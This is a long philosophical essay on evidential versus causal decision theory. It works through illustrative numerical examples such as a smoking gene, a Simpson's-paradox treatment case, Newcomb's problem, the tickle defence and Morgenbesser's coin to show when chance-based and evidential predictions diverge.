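In the smoking example, the evidential prediction exaggerates an effect that really exists. A hidden factor can also make a helpful action look harmful.

Suppose that half of the patients with some disease have a severe form of it and half have a mild form. Doctors can tell which is which, but patients cannot. Doctors treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. A severely ill patient has a 50% chance of recovering with treatment and a 30% chance without it. For a mildly ill patient, the chances are 90% and 70%. Treatment therefore adds 20 points to every patient's chance of recovery. (These figures are also illustrative.)

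Nine in ten treated patients are severely ill, and nine in ten untreated patients are mildly ill. The evidential predictions of recovery are

- with treatment: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 54%
- without treatment: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 66%.

The expected-chance predictions are

- with treatment: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 70%
- without treatment: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 50%.

A patient who relied on the evidential predictions would refuse the treatment, which would lower her chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. Statisticians use the term Simpson's paradox for an effect that changes direction when the groups are combined.

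The reversal depends on how strongly doctors favor severe cases when choosing whom to treat. Severe cases have a 40-point lower chance of recovery than mild ones, with or without treatment. To cancel out the 20-point benefit, the share of severe cases must be 50 points higher among treated patients than among untreated ones. If doctors treated 75% of severe cases and 25% of mild ones, 60% of patients would recover in both groups, and the treatment would look useless. If doctors favored severe cases more strongly than this, the treatment would look harmful.

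A patient should still take into account what her doctor's behaviour reveals. Suppose her doctor recommends treatment, and doctors recommend it in exactly the cases where they would normally give it. Her credence that she is severely ill should rise to 90% before she decides. Her expected-chance predictions are then 54% if she accepts the treatment and 34% if she refuses it.

So 54% was an accurate forecast for a patient whose doctor recommends treatment. The mistake was to compare it with 66%, the recovery rate of patients whose doctors mostly saw no need to treat them. Once she has accounted for the recommendation, she should use the same credence about her illness to evaluate both options.

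### When to take the chances

In all these calculations, the agent is unsure about something that is already settled. The woman either has the gene or does not, and her chance of cancer depends on whether she has it. But chances change over time, as they do for the person in Lewis's labyrinth, and whether she would have the gene was itself once a matter of chance.

Consider the chances just before the woman's conception. Suppose that at that time there is a 30% chance that she will have the gene, and that the chances of her smoking and developing cancer are otherwise as before. Since chances obey the laws of probability, the chance of cancer given smoking at that time is

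(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 45.3%.

This equals the evidential prediction, but it is now an objective chance. Someone who knew all the chances at that time would be certain of a single chance hypothesis, and would remain certain of it under the supposition that the woman smokes. So Chance Independence would hold trivially, and Skyrms' formula would give 45.3%.

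If someone were going to make the woman smoke whatever her genes, she would still have a 30% chance of having the gene, so the calculation would be the same as before and would still give a 32% chance of cancer. The condition that fails is Rigidity of Chances, which requires credence in cancer, given smoking and the chance hypothesis, to be the same before the supposition as under it. Here that credence is 45.3% before the supposition and 32% under it.

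The hidden factor can therefore create a problem in two parts of Bradley's derivation. If the chance hypotheses specify whether the woman has the gene, they satisfy Rigidity, but we still have to ask whether supposing that she smokes should change her credence in them. If they don't specify whether she has the gene, her credence in them cannot change, but they do not satisfy Rigidity.

Early chances would also undermine Bradley's rule of choice, under which an agent who knows the conditional chances should choose the act that makes the good outcome more likely. Before the patient in the treatment example fell ill, there may have been an even chance that her illness would be severe. At that time, the chance of recovery was 54% given treatment and 66% given no treatment. An agent who applied the rule to these chances would refuse the treatment, even though it helps everyone.

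*Chance as a Guide to Life* deals with the problem by using the chances at the time of the choice. Nozick's would-be academic either has the disease or doesn't by then, so the chances already depend on which is true, and they don't reflect the correlation between the disease and his career.

The draft *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* generalizes this into a requirement that the objective chances at a time stay the same when conditioned on any truth about the past or present. Suppose the woman has the gene. Just before she decides whether to smoke, the chance of cancer given smoking is 60%, and conditioning on her having the gene doesn't change it. Before her conception, her having the gene was not yet a fact about the past or present, so conditioning on it would have raised the chance from 45.3% to 60%.

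Schwarz suggests using the chances shortly before the time of the supposed event, but does not try to specify exactly how long before. As a rough criterion, the examples suggest using the chances at a time after everything that influences both the action and the outcome has happened, but before the action has had any effects.

A variation on the labyrinth example shows why a fixed interval does not work. Suppose the walker will start running at a quarter to twelve only if she recognises that she is close to the centre. At eleven o'clock, her chance of reaching the centre by noon is much higher given that she will run, largely because running would be a sign that she is close. At a quarter to twelve, her position is already settled, so the chance given that she runs reflects only how much running would help from there. Half past eleven would be too early to assess the chance if she still had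 several forks to pass.

Using chances from too late a time causes the opposite error. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by damaging the lungs. People with damaged lungs have a 50% chance of cancer and everyone else has a 10% chance, and smoking raises the probability of damage from 20% to 80%. Smoking then raises the risk of cancer from 18% to 42%. But if the chance hypotheses specify whether the lungs are damaged, and the agent keeps her credence in them fixed, she will predict the same risk whether she smokes or not, because she has held constant the probability of lung damage, which smoking would change. Dependency hypotheses avoid this error because, by definition, the agent cannot affect which of them is true.

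It may be possible to keep the early chances without conditioning them on the act. Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, argues that Skyrms' Thesis wrongly identifies conditional chances with hypothetical chances. He proposes instead that the probability of "if A were done, X would follow" depends on the chance of X under the counterfactual supposition of A. Before the woman's conception, the conditional chance of cancer given smoking is 45.3%, but if supposing that she smokes leaves the chance of the gene at 30%, the chance of cancer under that supposition is 32%.

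This proposal builds the distinction between observing and intervening into the chances. That makes the timing less important, but it requires an explanation of what it means for a chance to hold under a supposition, whereas Skyrms' formula needs only ordinary conditional chances. If the chances are taken late enough to reflect the gene, the two approaches agree in this example, because the chance, 60% or 20%, is the same whether one conditions on smoking or supposes it.

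### How detailed the hypotheses must be

A chance hypothesis can leave out too much, even at the right time. Suppose the woman has taken a genetic test but has not seen the result. The test is positive for 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers, and its result does not influence who smokes. She uses two hypotheses, one for each result, and takes the chance of cancer under each from the records of smokers with that result.

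About 58% of smokers with a positive result develop cancer, and about 26% of smokers with a negative one. Her credence that her own result is positive should be 34%. Averaging the two rates gives

0.576 × 0.34 + 0.264 × 0.66 = 37%.

This is closer to 32% than the evidential prediction of 45.3% is, but still too high. Dividing people by test result removes only part of the gene's influence because the test is sometimes wrong. Each group therefore contains both carriers and non-carriers, and the carriers in each group are more likely to smoke.

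Any prediction based on the frequency of an outcome in a group can have this problem. The woman belongs to many groups, including smokers, smokers with positive results and, if she has the gene, smokers who carry it. Cancer is more common in some of these groups than in others, so anyone who equates chance with frequency must say which group's frequency is her chance of cancer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

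*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* gives the example of Alma, a mountaineer who can climb straight up to the summit or take a longer, safer path that may leave her too little time to get there. Her health affects both which route she chooses and whether she would succeed on the direct one. Choosing the direct route would be evidence that she is healthy, but she should not treat that evidence as a reason to choose it.

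Some figures, which the draft does not give, show how frequencies could mislead her. Suppose that half of all climbers are in good health, and that 90% of the healthy ones and 10% of the others choose the direct route. Healthy climbers succeed on it 90% of the time and the others 20% of the time. Everyone succeeds on the longer path 60% of the time. The success rate on the direct route is then 83%, which makes it look like the better choice. But if Alma thinks there is a 50% probability that she is healthy, her expected chance of success on the direct route is only

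0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55%.

She should take the longer path. If she knew she was ill, the case for it would be much stronger, because her chance on the direct route would be 20%.

The draft makes a similar objection to best-systems theories of chance. On these theories, chances are the probabilities in whichever system of laws best balances simplicity, strength and fit with what happens. Such a system can assign a chance to a single climb, but it might omit details of climbers' health to keep the laws simple. The resulting chance could then be wrong for Alma, even if the laws were an excellent summary of the world.

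*Chance as a Guide to Life* concludes that one should reject the typical versions of both evidential and causal decision theory. These versions can conflict with Bradley's rule of choice. Anyone who gives up that rule must either abandon the usual view of choice under known risks or hold that rationality requires different things of agents who know the chances and agents who don't. Bradley doubts that supporters of either theory would accept this.

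Bradley applies the same standard to a more artificial case, in which someone watches you toss a fair coin and controls its flight so that it always lands tails. He argues that the chance of heads given a toss depends on the whole situation and not just on the coin, so one half is the wrong figure even though the coin is fair.

These arguments show which chances an agent would need to use in Skyrms' formula, but not that she has access to them. Most published medical risks are frequencies in groups of people, so by this standard they are evidence about the chances, and a patient cannot simply put them into the formula. She needs hypotheses detailed enough to include every important influence on both her choice and the outcome, and a credence in each hypothesis. If she has never thought of the gene, none of her hypotheses will include it.

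*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* defines the chances at a time as the credences warranted by everything knowable at that time. A fact is knowable if there is a physically feasible way to establish it, so the woman's genes count even if nobody has tested her. But the draft also allows different sciences to restrict what the ideal reasoner knows in different ways. If a science left genes out, its ideal reasoner would put the chance of cancer given smoking at 45.3%, and the confounding would return. For choosing actions, the reasoner must therefore know about every common cause of the action and the outcome, whatever else a science leaves out.

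### Influences that come after the choice

Using the chances at the time of the choice solves the problem only for influences that are already facts by then. Bradley concedes in a footnote to *Chance as a Guide to Life* that the relation between conditional chance and causation is more complicated in general. Several effects of an action may be correlated because other factors help cause them.

For example, smoking and air pollution might each contribute to both a cough and cancer. When the woman decides whether to smoke, future pollution levels may still be a matter of chance. The chance of cancer given that she smokes and develops a cough is then higher than the chance given only that she smokes, partly because the cough is a sign of pollution. Curing the cough would not remove that part of the risk. If she only wants to know how likely cancer is if she smokes, the hidden role of pollution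 causes no error, because future pollution does not influence her present choice.

A hidden factor matters more when the action takes a long time. In his discussion of Rigidity, Bradley defines smoking as smoking twenty cigarettes a day for ten years. A woman can choose today to start, but whether she still smokes in ten years depends partly on what happens in between.

Suppose that when she starts, there is a 30% chance that she will develop an inflammation of the lungs within a year. If she does, there is a 20% chance that she will keep smoking for the full ten years, and if she does not, there is an 80% chance. Ten years of smoking gives her a 60% chance of cancer if she had the inflammation and a 20% chance if she did not. The chance of cancer given ten years of smoking is then

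(0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 24%.

If someone made her smoke for all ten years, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. The conditional chance is lower because people who smoke for all ten years are mostly those who never had the inflammation. Even if she knew every chance when she decided, she could still underestimate the danger of smoking for ten years by eight percentage points.

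She can avoid the error by dividing the action into steps. Today she can ask what would happen if she started smoking, taking into account that she might later stop. In a year she can ask what would happen if she continued, and by then she will either have had the inflammation or not.

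## Whether one's own choice can count as an intervention

Bradley illustrates how Chance Independence can fail with a genetic influence on cancer that is correlated with smoking, but this example does not fit his own definition of interventional supposition. Someone who supposes an intervention keeps her beliefs about the causes of the action, including the gene. The chance hypotheses differ only over the gene, so her credence in each of them also stays the same.

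The example works only if "intervention" has a looser meaning there than in the definition. In the strict sense, an intervention comes from outside and is independent of everything that normally influences the action. Chance Independence then holds by construction, provided that the chance hypotheses leave out anything the action would change. In the looser sense, an intervention is whatever brings the action about, which may be an ordinary decision with its own causes. Whether Chance Independence holds then depends on those causes.

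In the smoking example, the woman's prediction is 0.2 + 0.4q, where q is her credence that she has the gene, supposing she smokes. The prediction is 32% if an experimenter picks people at random and 40% if the experimenter relies on volunteers. If the supposed intervention is the kind of decision that people in the population ordinarily make, her prediction is the same as the evidential one, 45.3%.

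Bradley's example of an intervention, a freely made choice, fits either meaning. If a free choice is one that the gene does not influence, it is a strict intervention, but the woman has no obvious reason to think her choice will be free in this sense. If a free choice is only one that nobody forces on her, then 80% of carriers freely choose to smoke, and her choice is evidence about her genes.

### Forecasting an outcome and measuring an effect

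The correct prediction depends partly on its purpose. One standard is how often the outcome occurs among agents who make the same choice. The evidential predictions are correct by that standard, at 45.3% for smoking and 13.9% for not smoking. A doctor who told each of the 380 smokers that she had a 32% risk of cancer would expect about 122 cases, but there would be 172.

A prediction can also be correct about the difference an action makes. The expected-chance predictions, 32% and 22%, are correct by this standard because they differ by the ten percentage points that smoking contributes. Each pair of predictions is correct by only one of the two standards.

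The two standards can even give opposite answers. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, gives the example of owning a Rolex instead of a Timex. Learning that you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, because mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes you poorer.

An agent choosing between two actions needs to know only the difference between their predicted risks, because adding the same amount to both would not change which action is better. The woman would decide equally well with predictions of 32% and 22% or 45% and 35%. A pair of predictions could therefore pass both tests, and according to one well-known defence of evidential decision theory, a self-aware agent already has such a pair.

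### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a hidden factor can influence a decision only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, a woman who notices the urge has evidence about the gene before she decides, and her decision adds none. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the urge.

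Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in steps. Let C be the presence of the gene, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the gene works only through these, then

P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).

An agent who knows her own mind is certain of T, so for her P(A|C) = P(A | not C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C|A) = P(C | not A), which means that smoking is no longer evidence of the gene. Her evidential and expected-chance predictions then agree, and evidential and causal decision theory lead to the same choice.

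Suppose that the people in the smoking example smoked exactly when they had the urge. A woman who has it should be 63% confident that she has the gene, whatever she goes on to do. Her predictions are

- if she smokes: 0.6 × 0.632 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 45.3%
- if she refrains: 0.5 × 0.632 + 0.1 × 0.368 = 35.3%.

For a woman with the urge to smoke, the forecast for smoking is 45.3%, which matches the cancer rate among smokers. It is ten points higher than her forecast for not smoking, and that difference is the true effect. A woman without the urge would get forecasts of 23.9% and 13.9%, which also differ by ten points. Comparing 45.3% with 13.9% is misleading because it uses the first woman's forecast for smoking and the second woman's forecast for not smoking.

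However, the records alone cannot support the figure of 35.3%. Nobody in them had the urge and refrained, so they give no cancer rate for such people, and the conditional probability is undefined if refraining has probability zero. The woman therefore has to rely on chance hypotheses rather than a frequency. She must assume that the urge does not itself affect cancer, and that carriers who resist it face the same risk as carriers who never felt it.

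The gene may also affect her choice in ways other than through the urge. Suppose it also weakens self-control, so that among people with the urge, 90% of carriers give in, compared with 60% of non-carriers. The woman's credence that she has the gene should then be 72% if she smokes and 30% if she refrains. Her evidential predictions are 48.8% and 22%, a difference of almost 27 points, even though she was fully aware of her urge. Eells held that common causes do not affect how an agent gets from beliefs and desires to a decision, because training and other influences on her rationality would overwhelm them. That seems optimistic for a gene that affects impulse control. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives a parallel case for Newcomb's problem, in which the demon bases her prediction both on your inclination and on whether you will follow through with it.

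Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who fall short of it. Skyrms wrote that one could push the defence "very far, but not, I think, far enough". The philosopher Paul Horwich, who sided with Eells, replied that the cases it doesn't cover are too artificial to test a theory of choice, but the self-control example is not especially artificial.

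Simon Huttegger raised a different worry, that Eells never explained how an agent comes to know her own beliefs and desires so completely. His answer builds on Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent has a credence about what she will eventually do. She becomes more confident that she will take whichever option currently looks better, at a rate proportional to the difference in expected value, and then recalculates the expected values using her new credence. Huttegger added a process that gradually removes the correlation between her act and the hidden state while she deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, this leads an evidential reasoner to take both boxes.

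Khan tests the model on the Death in Damascus problem. Death has already predicted which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and will wait for you there, so whichever city you lean towards begins to look worse. Khan proves that the result here depends on the path by which the correlation disappears. Under one plausible version of the process, evidential reasoning does not settle on the answer that causal theorists give. The tickle defence therefore needs a further account of how self-knowledge develops.

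### Causation as a guide to what one's acts reveal

According to the tickle defence, the absence of correlation is a fact about how genes affect minds. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, builds it into the concept of causation. He proposes that causal beliefs, like beliefs about chance, serve as expert advice on how probable an agent should take an outcome to be given each of her possible actions. On this account, B depends causally on A if and only if an expert agent who cared about B would treat P(B|A) as different from P(B) when working out the value of bringing A about.

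It follows that the evidential and causal theories cannot disagree. If a woman takes her own decision to smoke as evidence that she has the gene, her mistake is in her inference, not in her choice of theory. She has applied to herself, as the one deciding, a correlation that holds for people she only observes. She can recognize this without checking whether she feels an urge to smoke. According to Price, knowing that smoking does not give anyone the gene is enough for her to conclude that P(gene | I smoke) should equal P(gene).

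Price's proposal implies that in Newcomb's problem, if your choice is evidence, from your own point of view, about what the demon put in the closed box, then the contents depend causally on your choice, even though she filled the box yesterday. Price accepts this and would take only the closed box. He allows others to keep a notion of causation that never runs backwards, but argues that a rational agent in such cases should then follow the evidence rather than the causes.

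In ordinary cases, the proposal depends on the claim that smoking gives the smoker herself no evidence that she has the gene, which Price supports with the tickle defence. The self-control example is therefore difficult for him too, because the woman's giving in to the urge seems to be evidence, for her, about her genes. Price must say either that she is wrong to treat it as evidence, even though carriers give in more often, or that smoking influences whether she has the gene, which he agrees would be absurd.

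### Choices as interventions

In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed that evidential and causal theorists share a principle of choice and disagree about which event to condition on. Stern reconstructs their argument. It uses an axiom of causal graphs, the Causal Markov Condition, which implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or one has conditioned on a common effect. Add to the smoking graph a variable I, the agent's intervention, which can set her smoking either way and which nothing else in the graph causes. I and the gene then have no causal connection, so they are independent:

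P(gene | I = smoke) = P(gene) = 30%.

An agent who conditions on intervening to smoke predicts a 32% risk of cancer, and an agent who conditions on smoking predicts 45.3%. Both use ordinary conditional probability. If a decision is an intervention, evidential and causal decision theory make the same recommendation.

The woman still has no reason to believe that her genes don't influence her choice. Someone facing Newcomb's demon has even less reason to think herself unpredictable. A defender of the proposal can answer that only interventions are genuine choices, and that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the woman should set aside the possibility that her genes influence her, however probable she thinks it is, and decide as if she were intervening. This gives her the correct effect of smoking but not an accurate forecast, since she thinks she is probably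 not intervening.

Stern finds a less obvious gap. The Causal Markov Condition is plausible for objective probabilities, but events with no causal connection can still be correlated in someone's credences. In his example, one of two weather forecasters is right, and you have no idea which. The pessimist gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai on the same day. The optimist gives 40% for each. Both treat the two events as independent. Your credence in bad air in Shanghai should start at 60%. If you then see rain in New Orleans, your credence that the pessimist is right should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and your credence in bad air in Shanghai should rise to about 67%.

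The same thing can happen with one's own choice. Suppose a woman is 30% confident in a hypothesis under which she has an 80% chance of choosing to smoke and a 60% chance of cancer if she does. She is 70% confident in another, under which both chances are 20%. As before, her evidential prediction is a 45.3% chance of cancer if she smokes. Her uncertainty about the chances is enough to produce this figure, even if no gene or anything else connects the choice with the disease.

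Stern's remedy is a condition on the chances of choices. Suppose that every hypothesis the agent takes seriously treats her choice A and some state Y as independent, and that they all give A the same chance c. If w_i is her credence in hypothesis i and ch_i gives the chances according to it, her credence in A given Y is

Σ w_i × c × ch_i(Y) / Σ w_i × ch_i(Y) = c.

Her credence in A without Y is also c, so A and Y are independent for her. The covariance in the formula for the gap between the two predictions is zero because the probability of the action is the same under every hypothesis.

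Either of two conditions would secure this. Chance Transparency requires an agent who makes a genuine choice to be certain of her chance of choosing each option. Chance Indifference requires all her options to have the same chance, so nothing inclines her towards one over another. Transparency is close to what the tickle defence needed. In the self-control example, the woman knows her urge but not whether her chance of giving in is 90% or 60%, so giving in is evidence about the gene.

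Stern thinks Indifference does more than Transparency, because it also covers people who have evidence about the effects of their choice. For example, a pregnant woman might learn from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could be the cause, and the condition is much more dangerous. Given the low weight, her smoking would be evidence against the condition, though smoking could not prevent it. Transparency does not help, since the correlation would remain even if she knew all the chances. But given the oracle's news, the chance that she smokes is more than one half. By the standard of Indifference, she no longer has a genuine choice, so decision theory cannot be used to advise her as things stand.

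Indifference is a demanding condition. Nobody in the smoking example meets it, because each person's chance of smoking is either 80% or 20%. Stern does not insist that the condition holds. He suggests that if it is a naive assumption about how people choose, that could be an argument against causal decision theory for anyone who defends the theory by treating choices as interventions.

### When the past may settle the choice

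In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that the right method depends on whether the agent thinks that facts beyond her influence already determine what she will do. He begins with a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You are certain that yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws of nature, determines whether you raise your arm. Let P be the proposition that they determine that you will not raise it. If you raise your arm, you win $10 if P is true and lose $1 if P is false. If you keep your arm down, you win $1 if P is true and lose $10 if P is false.

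You cannot influence what happened yesterday or the laws of nature, and raising your arm pays $9 more whatever they are. Under standard causal decision theory, you should therefore raise it. But if you raise it, the proposition is false, so you lose $1. If you keep it down, the proposition is true, so you win $1. Ahmed and Kment conclude that you should keep it down.

Kment's diagnosis is that causal theorists count possibilities that they should ignore. When you evaluate an option, he argues, you should hold fixed the facts that your decision does not affect, and assume that they leave the option open. If those facts determine your action, the only possibilities left are ones in which you take the option, so you are in effect conditioning on it, as an evidential theorist would. If they do not determine it, no possibility drops out, and you should reason as a causal theorist does. Let D be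 the proposition that the unaffected facts settle whether you do A. The value of A is then

P(D | A is possible) × EV(A | D) + P(not D | A is possible) × CV(A | not D),

where EV is the evidential value, CV is the causal value, and "possible" means compatible with the unaffected facts.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent should take one box if she is certain that such facts determine her choice, and both boxes if she is certain that they do not. Kment notes that the causal part of his theory resembles Skyrms's. The main differences are that Kment's hypotheses cover all unaffected facts, not just those causally relevant to the outcome, and that he evaluates each option on the assumption that it is possible.

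Applied to the smoking example, the formula makes the woman's predictions depend on her view of determinism. Suppose that she is 50% confident that the past settles whether she smokes, and that this is independent of everything else she believes about smoking. If the past does settle it, there is a 38% probability that it leaves smoking open. On the assumption that she can smoke, her credence in determinism therefore falls to 28%. On the assumption that she can refrain, it falls only to 38%. Her predictions are

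- if she smokes: 0.28 × 45.3% + 0.72 × 32% = 35.7%
- if she refrains: 0.38 × 13.9% + 0.62 × 22% = 18.9%.

The difference is about 17 points. With the values used earlier (100 for avoiding cancer and 20 for the pleasure of smoking), she should smoke. If she became certain of determinism, the difference would rise to 31 points and she should not smoke. This is hard to accept, because she has no influence over her genes in either case, and smoking is no more harmful in one than in the other.

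Adam Elga builds on bets like Ahmed's with two problems in which you either raise your hand or don't. In the first, your choice is a bet for or against a deterministic theory that you are confident is true. The second is a Newcomb problem about whether, according to that theory, the early state of the world leads you to raise your hand. Elga proves that no method of supposition supports both betting on the theory and making the causal theorist's choice in the Newcomb problem.

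The proof assumes that you bring the same credences to both problems. Fusco denies this on behalf of causal theorists. Learning what the prizes are changes how likely you think you are to choose each option. Since you believe the laws predict your choice, your credences about the laws and the past change too. So although you began both problems with the same credences, the ones you use at the end of deliberation can differ.

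### Egan's objection and the collapse result

If an agent's credences can change during deliberation, she might ask which ones to use. In 2007 Andy Egan argued that causal decision theory uses the wrong ones, because it holds fixed the agent's initial view of what her act would cause. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* examines his example, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion makes people murderous and ruins their aim. Mary is fairly confident that her aim is good, and doubts that she will shoot.

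Some illustrative figures show the problem. Suppose that Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 20%. She thinks there is a 90% probability that she shoots if she has it and 5% if she doesn't. Her chance of hitting is 10% with the lesion and 90% without it. The expected-chance prediction is that she would hit with probability

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 74%.

But if she shoots, her credence that she has the lesion should rise to 82%, and her credence in a hit should fall to about 25%. Egan thinks she obviously should not shoot. She can foresee what she will believe once she acts, and those beliefs will be based on more evidence than her current ones. He therefore proposes that she still ask what would happen if she shot, as causal theorists do, but answer using the credences she would have after learning that she had shot.

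Egan agrees with causal theorists that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he needs a theory that differs from the evidential one. Fusco shows that his proposal does not provide it. The proof comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave an early statement of causal decision theory in 1978. They assume that when A is true, "if A were done, X would follow" is true exactly when X is. Then

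P(A → X | A) = P(A → X and A) / P(A) = P(X and A) / P(A) = P(X|A).

Fusco extends the result to theories that use chances, so it does not depend on there being a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. In Skyrms' formula, Egan's proposal amounts to replacing the weight P(Ch_A) with P(Ch_A|A):

Σ ch(X|A) × P(Ch_A|A) = P(X|A).

This is the equation Bradley derives for evidential supposition. Lewis had already warned in 1981, in a passage Price quotes, that using the conditional credences of dependency hypotheses would produce "nothing different from V", where V is his name for evidential value. If we make this substitution, Mary should not shoot, but people should also take one box, and the woman should avoid smoking because of the gene.

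Causal theorists can use the result against Egan. They already reject the evidential theory because of Newcomb's problem, and his argument turns out to be another way of arguing for it. But this doesn't answer his question, since Mary will have better evidence about her aim once she has decided.

James Joyce replies that Mary should let her credences change before she acts. His method, as Khan describes it, resembles Skyrms's model of deliberation. At first shooting looks better, so Mary becomes more confident that she will shoot. That raises her credence that she has the lesion, which makes shooting look worse. Suppose that a hit would be as good as a miss would be bad, that not shooting is neutral, and that her credence in the lesion given each choice stays fixed. The process stops when her credence that she will shoot reaches about 60%. Her credence in the lesion is then 50%, and so is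 her credence that she would hit. Causal decision theory no longer requires her to shoot, but it still permits shooting, which Egan thinks it should forbid.

Fusco prefers to question the rule that an agent who learns E should always adopt the credences P(X|E). Some sentences, such as "it might rain", don't fit this rule. Accepting that sentence should leave your credence in rain above zero, but if you had ruled out rain, conditioning on any proposition would keep it at zero. Fusco suggests that claims about what the chances would be if one acted may also have their own update rule. After doing A, an agent would set her credence in X to the average of the chances X would have if she did A, weighted by her confidence in each hypothesis before she acted.

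Under that rule, Mary would still be 74% confident of a hit after firing, so she would have no better-informed future opinion to defer to. But the rule would make predictions less accurate. The woman who takes up smoking would still believe that her risk of cancer is 32%, while anyone who only saw her smoking would put it at 45.3%. An insurer who offered every smoker bets at her odds would make money.

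## When knowledge of the outcome overrides the chances

A hidden factor creates a problem for an agent who is unsure which chance hypothesis is true. But the expected-chance prediction can also be wrong when the agent has information about the outcome that the chances do not reflect, even if she knows the conditional chances exactly and nothing influences both the action and the outcome.

The best known of Schwarz's examples is Morgenbesser's coin, named after the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads, but you did not bet on it. If you had bet on heads, you would presumably have won, as long as your betting would not have affected the toss. But just before the toss, the chance of winning given a bet on heads was 1/2, so Skyrms' formula gives 1/2 as the probability that you would have won.

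You are certain of the chances here, so Chance Independence holds, but the rule connecting credence with conditional chance, P(X | A, Ch_A) = ch(X|A), fails. Suppose you remember the coin landing heads but have forgotten whether you bet. Your credence that you won, given that you bet on heads and that the coin was fair, should be 1, but the rule gives 1/2.

In another of Schwarz's examples, a cat slips into a laboratory and spends the night in one of two rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation is 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2. In the morning the cat comes out unharmed. According to Skyrms' formula, you should be 2% confident that it would have survived a night in room 2. Schwarz thinks you should be much more confident, because the cat may well have been in room 2, in which case it did survive a night there.

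To put a figure on this, suppose you originally thought the two rooms equally likely. The cat's survival should raise your credence that it was in room 2 to 2/3. If it was in room 1, its chance of surviving in room 2 instead would have been 2%. Your credence should therefore be

1 × 2/3 + 0.02 × 1/3 = 67%.

The evidential prediction is wrong too. You know that the cat survived, so your credence that it survived given that it was in room 2 is 100%, which violates the rule about chance. Rigidity of Chances also fails, because your credence in survival, given room 2 and the chances, falls from 100% to 67% when you suppose that the cat was there.

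The calculation assumes that supposing something you already know should not change your credences. *Supposing the truth* defends this assumption with a simpler case. If you saw someone toss a coin and saw it land heads, then supposing that it was tossed, your credence that it landed heads should be 1, but Skyrms' formula again gives 1/2. Bradley's general conditions on supposition do not determine whether the assumption is correct, because they require unchanged credences only when one supposes something trivially true.

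In Schwarz's third example, you have yet to decide whether to toss a fair coin. If you toss it, you gain one unit of value if it lands heads and lose one if it lands tails. If you don't, you get nothing. You expect to toss it, and you have good reason to think that it will land heads. If your credence in heads is 60%, tossing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so you should toss. Skyrms' formula makes tossing worth nothing, because it gives heads and tails equal weight.

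Schwarz argues that you can rationally be 60% confident of an outcome that you know has a 50% chance. The chance might come from statistical mechanics, which assigns probabilities without specifying the exact state of every particle, while you have precise control over that state when you toss the coin. Bradley could object that the chance should then reflect your control, as he says of a case in which someone controls a fair coin's flight. But Schwarz holds that such confidence can also be rational when the toss is fundamentally random.

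The following table compares these cases with the smoking gene:

| Case | Evidential prediction | Expected-chance prediction | Credence under the supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer if the woman smokes | 45.3% | 32% | 32% |
| Winning if you had bet on heads | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Survival if the cat had been in room 2 | 100% | 2% | 67% |
| Heads if the optimist tosses | 60% | 50% | 60% |

We can tell the two problems apart by imagining that someone tells the agent the true conditional chances. The woman would then know her risk of cancer, and her evidential and expected-chance predictions would agree. In the other cases the agent already knows the chances, so the covariance in the earlier formula is zero, but the predictions still differ.

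### Inadmissible information

If you see the coin land heads, you have what Lewis called inadmissible evidence, which bears on the outcome directly and not just through its chance. Skyrms restricts his formula to credences that incorporate no information about the world. This would exclude inadmissible evidence, but it would also exclude every real agent. Schwarz considers a weaker restriction that allows the agent any evidence except inadmissible information about the outcome of a relevant chance process.

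Knowing an outcome does not always violate this restriction. *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* (Leitgeb, 2012) discusses an example from Adams in which a box has two buttons, a and b, and a light that goes on if someone has pushed exactly one of them. The probability that someone pushed a is one in a thousand, and the independent probability that someone pushed b is one in a million. Before you see whether the light is on, you are 99.9% confident that it is on given that someone pushed b.

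Once the light goes on, it is almost certain that someone pushed a and nobody pushed b, so if someone had pushed b as well, the light would have stayed off. Skyrms' formula gives this answer because seeing the light changes your credences in the chance hypotheses, which the formula uses as weights. Your credence that a was left alone is now about 0.1%, so the expected chance of the light going on if someone had pushed b is also about 0.1%.

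Schwarz thinks people usually satisfy the restriction when they need to suppose something. The relevant chance process has not happened yet if the supposition is about the future, and may never happen if the supposition is false, so it is hard to get inadmissible evidence about the outcome.

A deliberating agent is in an even better position if she uses the chances at the time of her choice. Suppose you see a coin land heads before you decide whether to bet on heads. The chance that it landed heads is now 1, so the formula correctly predicts that you would win. Only information about what happens after the choice can override these chances. An agent reviewing a past decision is more likely to have inadmissible information, because she often knows how things turned out.

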